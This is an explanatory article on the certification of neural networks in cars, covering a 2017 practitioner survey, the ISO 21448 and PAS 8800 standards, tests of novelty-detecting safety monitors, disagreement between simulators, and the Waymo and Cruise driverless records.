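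Borg and colleagues also looked for pairs of answers that rose and fell together, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The strongest correlation, 0.91, was between the ratings for state-space explosion and transparency. They took this as a sign that the two problems are closely connected in large networks, but many respondents may not have distinguished between them. People who knew more about machine learning tended to rate both as more important (0.54 for state-space explosion and 0.61 for transparency). These two challenges also had among the most missing answers, so they may have been hard for non-experts to judge.

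Respondents who thought their organisation was well prepared tended to give more importance to systems engineering (a correlation of 0.57) and to see more promise in process guidelines (0.37). Borg and colleagues suggest that mature organisations have moved on to "the bigger picture", but only ten respondents felt well prepared, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers also compared all the rated answers with one another, about 120 pairs in total. About six pairs would pass the usual test of statistical significance even if none of the answers were related. With some 40 answers per pair, the 0.91 correlation is far too high to be due to chance, but the 0.37 could be.

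The survey's convenience sample also provides little evidence about engineers in general, and the article does not separate the 20 automotive respondents from the rest when it reports what "industry" thinks. Other surveys in the field have similar limits. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) draws on a 2019 survey of 129 people but also pools several industries. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) surveyed people recruited mainly through the researchers' professional network, and 59 per cent of the respondents worked at research institutes.

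The survey is weakest as support for the safety cage. Borg and colleagues write that the workshops and the survey respondents both motivated them to pursue it, but the cage was not among the solutions that respondents could rate. The clearest support came from one automotive architect, who wrote in a free-text answer that autonomous driving would have to stay within "guard rails". The survey also cannot have prompted the decision to pursue the cage because, according to Englund and colleagues, the team applied for funding for a project to develop it on 13 June 2017, more than two weeks before the survey opened. Applying then was not improper, since planning the next project was one purpose of the workshops. But the workshop participants who favoured the cage had heard a good deal about it from the researchers.

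### What other practitioners have said

An interview study from about the same time ranked the challenges differently. Knauss and colleagues interviewed 26 experts in five countries about testing automated vehicles and identified 13 challenges. *Critical Scenario Identification for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, 2022) reports that the two most prominent were making simulation support realistic testing and coping with the explosion of test scenarios. The second is close to state-space explosion, which Borg and colleagues had presented as more of an academic concern. Knauss and colleagues asked a different question, about testing whole vehicles, but engineers evidently worried about the number of possible situations too.

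Engineers still ask similar questions about testing. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports on work with 21 practitioners at a long-established car company. The paper doesn't name the company, but two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars, a partner in SMILE. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing, and five, mostly different people, rated them out of 5. Several of the questions could have come from the 2017 workshops: what coverage metrics to use (3.2), how to handle an infinite number of scenarios (3.2) and how to test the quality of data (3.6). The question of whether engineers can believe their simulations scored 4.2.

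The two top-rated questions, which scored 4.4 each, were about end-to-end systems, the design that Salay and colleagues had advised ISO not to encourage. The practitioners wanted to know how such a design changes verification and validation, and how to argue that the testing is complete. The researchers searched 1,389 papers and found 16 relevant to the first question, all on generating dangerous test scenarios, but only one relevant to the second. The ratings came from a small sample of five people at one company. Some of their colleagues reported seeing a perception system partly or completely miss pedestrians because of the colour of their clothing, the sort of failure that the animal detector was meant to illustrate.

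For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Simulation, which the 2017 respondents had found promising, was by then widely used, but the interviewees complained that it wasn't realistic enough. Lighting, shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce, so a simulator that is good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be useless for testing what its cameras detect. One engineer added that a network can behave differently after developers compress it to fit the vehicle's computer. The interviewees used mileage targets, coverage figures, certification tests and their own experience to decide when to stop testing. None of them reported a generally effective way to set acceptance criteria or to argue that a learned system is safe.

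## Standards, experiments and driverless cars since 2019

In January 2019, the same month Borg and colleagues' article came out, ISO published ISO/PAS 21448, the first of the new standards they had called for. In their conclusion, they mention that it was still in preparation and admit that they did not know what was in it.

A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO issues quickly because an industry needs something to work from. ISO then has six years to turn it into a full standard or withdraw it. This one became a full standard in June 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, usually called ISO 21448. It covers situations that ISO 26262 leaves out, where the car is dangerous even though nothing has broken. The cause may be a poor specification, such as one that lists deer and elk but omits loose horses, or a detector that isn't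 good enough at meeting a sound specification.

The method is mostly a search for unsafe situations. As Henriksson, Berger and colleagues explain in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), engineers sort situations into four groups by whether they are safe and whether they are known. If a test drive reveals that the animal detector misses deer standing in front of a hedge, that situation moves from "unknown unsafe" to "known unsafe", and more training images may then make it safe. Nobody can count the situations that remain unknown, so it is hard to decide when to stop looking.

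### New standards built on the old one

ISO 21448 applies to any system that depends on complex sensors to interpret its surroundings, whether or not it uses machine learning. ISO's document on AI itself, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*), came out in 2024, almost six years after the article. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover AI systems that run as built but perform badly.

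*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates the charge left in a battery, places the trained model under PAS 8800. The complete vehicle function stays under ISO 26262, as does a conventional component that prepares the model's input, even if it is part of the AI system. In the animal-detection example, ISO 26262 would cover the code that resizes the camera image, and PAS 8800 would cover the network. The hazard analysis would stay under the existing standards, because ISO left it out of PAS 8800.

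PAS 8800 has clauses on deriving safety requirements, managing data, testing, and monitoring the system once cars are on the road, including how to retrain and re-approve it. It sets out a separate life cycle for datasets, from requirements to maintenance. The developer has to combine all this in an assurance argument for the particular project. ISO says the document does not specify in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptable because AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too fast, for one document to do so.

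A fourth document, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on designing, testing and monitoring whole driving systems at levels 3 and 4 of automation. A level 3 car drives itself but may need a person to take over, while a level 4 car needs nobody to do so within set conditions. One annex applies PAS 8800 to these systems.

| Document | Current text | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
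|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | December 2018 | Harm from malfunctions | Third edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 | June 2022 | Harm from poor specification or performance | Second edition at working-draft stage since July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | AI elements in vehicles | ISO decided to revise it in February 2026 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | Automated driving systems, levels 3 and 4 | ISO decided to revise it in December 2025 |

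It is not yet clear how much the third edition of ISO 26262 will cover machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* went out for a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. Its scope still excludes nominal performance and does not mention machine learning. But Part 8 covers supporting processes, such as change management, and Part 6, on software, matters most here. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, predicted in its blog post *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning, but work on the edition had barely started then. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), slides from the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, gives the end of 2027 as the likely publication date.

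Borg and colleagues asked for "novel standards rather than incremental updates". ISO has since written separate documents, but their content is largely incremental. It describes PAS 8800 as a "tailoring or extension" of the two older standards, and one annex is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. In the August 2024 draft, that annex included a section on adapting Part 6, which is close to what Salay and colleagues had recommended in 2017. PAS 8800 is still provisional, and under the six-year rule ISO has until the end of 2030 to replace it with a full standard.

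Aviation acted earlier than the car industry on machine learning, as Borg and colleagues might have expected. In 2019, two standards committees, SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114, began work on a joint aviation standard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine-learning applications in December 2021, three years before PAS 8800, and expanded it in 2024. There is less evidence of the transfer of knowledge to carmakers that Borg and colleagues recommended. The introduction to PAS 8800 lists five related publications in a table, all of them either general AI documents or standards for road vehicles.

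### What became of the workshops' four questions

The engineers in the 2017 workshops asked whether a neural network is a software unit or a larger component. PAS 8800 now has an annex on identifying the software units within a system based on neural networks. The annex is "informative", meaning it offers advice and sets no requirements.

They had also asked whether they could treat a misclassification as a hardware failure. In its statement of scope, ISO lists "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors as separate sources of risk. A working network that fails to recognise a deer has an output insufficiency. A misclassification therefore appears not to be a hardware failure, and a company would have little support for applying the standard's target rates for hardware failures to it.

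How much test coverage is enough remains an open question. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes PAS 8800 as "strictly non-prescriptive" about implementation, because it specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify and quantify it.

PAS 8800 partly answers the question of metrics. It lists typical performance metrics, and its clause on safety requirements covers measurements and thresholds, so accuracy targets now have a place in the requirements. Which metrics are good enough is still unsettled. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, shows that ISO's working group on AI began a report on that subject only on 2 June 2026. The group started a companion report the same day, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

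Meanwhile carmakers have become interested in large language models, a newer kind of network. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines their use in vehicles and finds the existing solutions for PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for them. One difficulty is latency, the delay before the model answers. Another is that a carmaker may buy a model that another company trained for general use, so the carmaker's safety engineers depend on work they did not do and may not be able to inspect. Borg and colleagues had observed that safety standards inevitably lag behind research, and PAS 8800 seems to lag too.

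### Testing the monitor

Members of the SMILE team soon tested whether novelty detection was as ready for a safety cage as the 2019 article had claimed. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, proposed a common way to compare monitors, which they called supervisors. They specified seven measures of performance and six pairings of familiar images with unfamiliar ones that a monitor should detect. Four of the pairings were about driving, including one of a sunny simulated highway with fog and another of real daytime driving with night driving.

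Their simplest monitor looks only at how confident the network is. An image classifier normally ends by giving each category a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The monitor takes the largest of these and subtracts it from 1:

anomaly score = 1 − (largest probability)

If the network gives "deer" a probability of 0.98, the score is 0.02 and the monitor accepts the image. If the highest probability for any label is only 0.40, the score is 0.60, and the monitor rejects the image when the engineers have set the threshold below 0.60.

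Henriksson and colleagues tried this on a network that sorted small everyday pictures into ten categories with 91.9 per cent accuracy. The monitor would give a random unfamiliar picture a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the "unfamiliar" pictures showed kinds of animals and vehicles the network knew, which made the task harder. But the network made mistakes even on the pictures with the lowest scores, so no threshold would have removed all the errors.

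In the 2022 paper, Henriksson and colleagues compared three monitors on four networks. One monitor, ODIN, alters each image slightly before measuring confidence, because this affects familiar and unfamiliar images differently. Another, OpenMax, compares the network's response to an image with its responses to the training images. For each of the 12 combinations of monitor and network, the researchers set the threshold so that the monitor caught 95 per cent of the unfamiliar images, then counted how many familiar ones it wrongly rejected.

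| Unfamiliar images | Familiar images rejected: best combination | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday pictures from another collection | 46% | 72% |
| House numbers from street photographs | 10% | 67% |
| Random coloured noise | 0.5% | 99.8% |

The strangest results were for noise, which a person would spot at once. One combination of network and monitor detected it almost perfectly. But one of the networks was usually more confident about noise than about real pictures, so all three monitors did worse than a coin toss at detecting noise with that network. No monitor was clearly the best. By the researchers' overall measure of how well a monitor separates the two kinds of image, ODIN came first in six of the 12 comparisons, the simple confidence monitor in five and OpenMax in one. The monitors tended to improve as the networks became more accurate, but an engineer could not assume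 that a monitor that worked with one network would work with another.

These were small general pictures, and a monitor designed for one camera and one kind of road might do much better. But even a much better monitor would share the animal detector's problem with rare events. If 1 per cent of 10,000 frames from a car's camera are novel, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, it raises 90 useful alarms and 495 needless ones. About 85 per cent of its alarms are then needless, and it still misses ten novel frames. At ten frames a second, the 10,000 frames cover less than 17 minutes of driving, with a needless alarm every two seconds on average. Raising the threshold would give fewer alarms but more misses. A monitor that matched the best result in the first row of the table would catch 95 of the 100 novel frames but raise nearly 4,600 needless alarms.

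How often a monitor can acceptably raise an alarm depends on what the car does in response. Slowing down slightly every few minutes might be tolerable, but making an emergency stop that often would not be. A monitor can also reject part of an image instead of all of it. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) tested this on street scenes, using networks that label every pixel. Rejecting the doubtful pixels greatly reduced the errors among those that remained, but it also leaves the car less of the scene to work from.

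*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a different kind of monitor. Engineers write formal limits on how the AI component may behave, and a separate program checks them while the car is running. The paper presents this program as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and as a route to certification even at ASIL D. Engineers can inspect these rules, which they cannot do with a neural network that judges novelty, but the monitor can catch only errors that break a rule. For example, a rule that objects do not vanish between two frames is easy to check, but it would not help with a deer that the network never detected.

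In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) from the SMILE project published a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of a system that automatically brakes for pedestrians. The system combines a radar, a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, and a novelty detector. The researchers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, and publicly released both the software and the safety case. This answers the 2017 complaint that nobody knew how to build a safety case around a neural network, but only for a demonstrator in a simulator with a deliberately narrow set of road conditions. The system's task is also easier than a driverless car's, since it only assists a human driver.

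### One test, two simulators

Borg and colleagues had also recommended heavy use of simulation, and PAS 8800 gives it a formal role. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, the standard requires developers to generate artificial edge cases to find gaps in the data and the model. Borg was among the researchers who examined how far simulation results can be trusted.

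In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg and another group of colleagues tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A search algorithm varied details such as the pedestrian's path and speed to find situations in which the car nearly hit somebody. It found dangerous situations in both simulators. But when the researchers ran identical scenarios in both, the cars and pedestrians moved differently, and a scenario could end in a safety violation in only one of them. The researchers recommended using more than one simulator.

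That advice is sensible but limited. If two simulators disagree, at least one misrepresents the road, and only a physical test can show which. Even simulators that agree may share a mistake, for instance in how they render low sun on a wet surface. A simulated crash is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a thousand simulated drives without a crash are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

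### Cars with nobody at the wheel

In 2019, Borg and colleagues wrote that industry was far from certifying neural networks for driverless use on public roads, and that the safety arguments for existing systems all relied on a human who could take over. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was already an exception, because in late 2017 it had begun testing cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public there in 2020, and by 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities.

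Waymo published an account of its safety case in 2023. It groups hazards into those from the vehicle's hardware and software, those from the car's behaviour in traffic, and those from running the service. The account describes how the company builds its argument but does not include all the evidence, so outsiders have had to rely mainly on the crash record. Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or a death.

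This is strong evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers where they operated, even though the company did the analysis. The evidence on deaths is much weaker because they are so rare. Americans have about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower.

The crash record is also evidence about a whole service. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, stay in areas the company has mapped, and can request advice from remote staff. A camera network could miss a pedestrian many times without affecting the crash figures if the lidar detected the person each time. An engineer therefore cannot use the record to determine how often the network is wrong, or whether it would be safe in another car with fewer sensors. The record also covers software that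 Waymo has since changed.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, a manoeuvre meant to be safe, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The crash shows that a safety cage's fallback also needs accurate information about what is around the car. Even a conventional program that an engineer can read line by line would have made the same mistake given the same wrong information.

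Regulators have allowed driverless cars on the road without a way to prove that their neural networks are correct. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the driving software in advance. In California, a company also needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to operate driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in them. The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. Authorities there examine the manufacturer's safety management and safety argument and have the vehicle tested. They approve the driving system as part of the vehicle and do not certify its neural networks separately.
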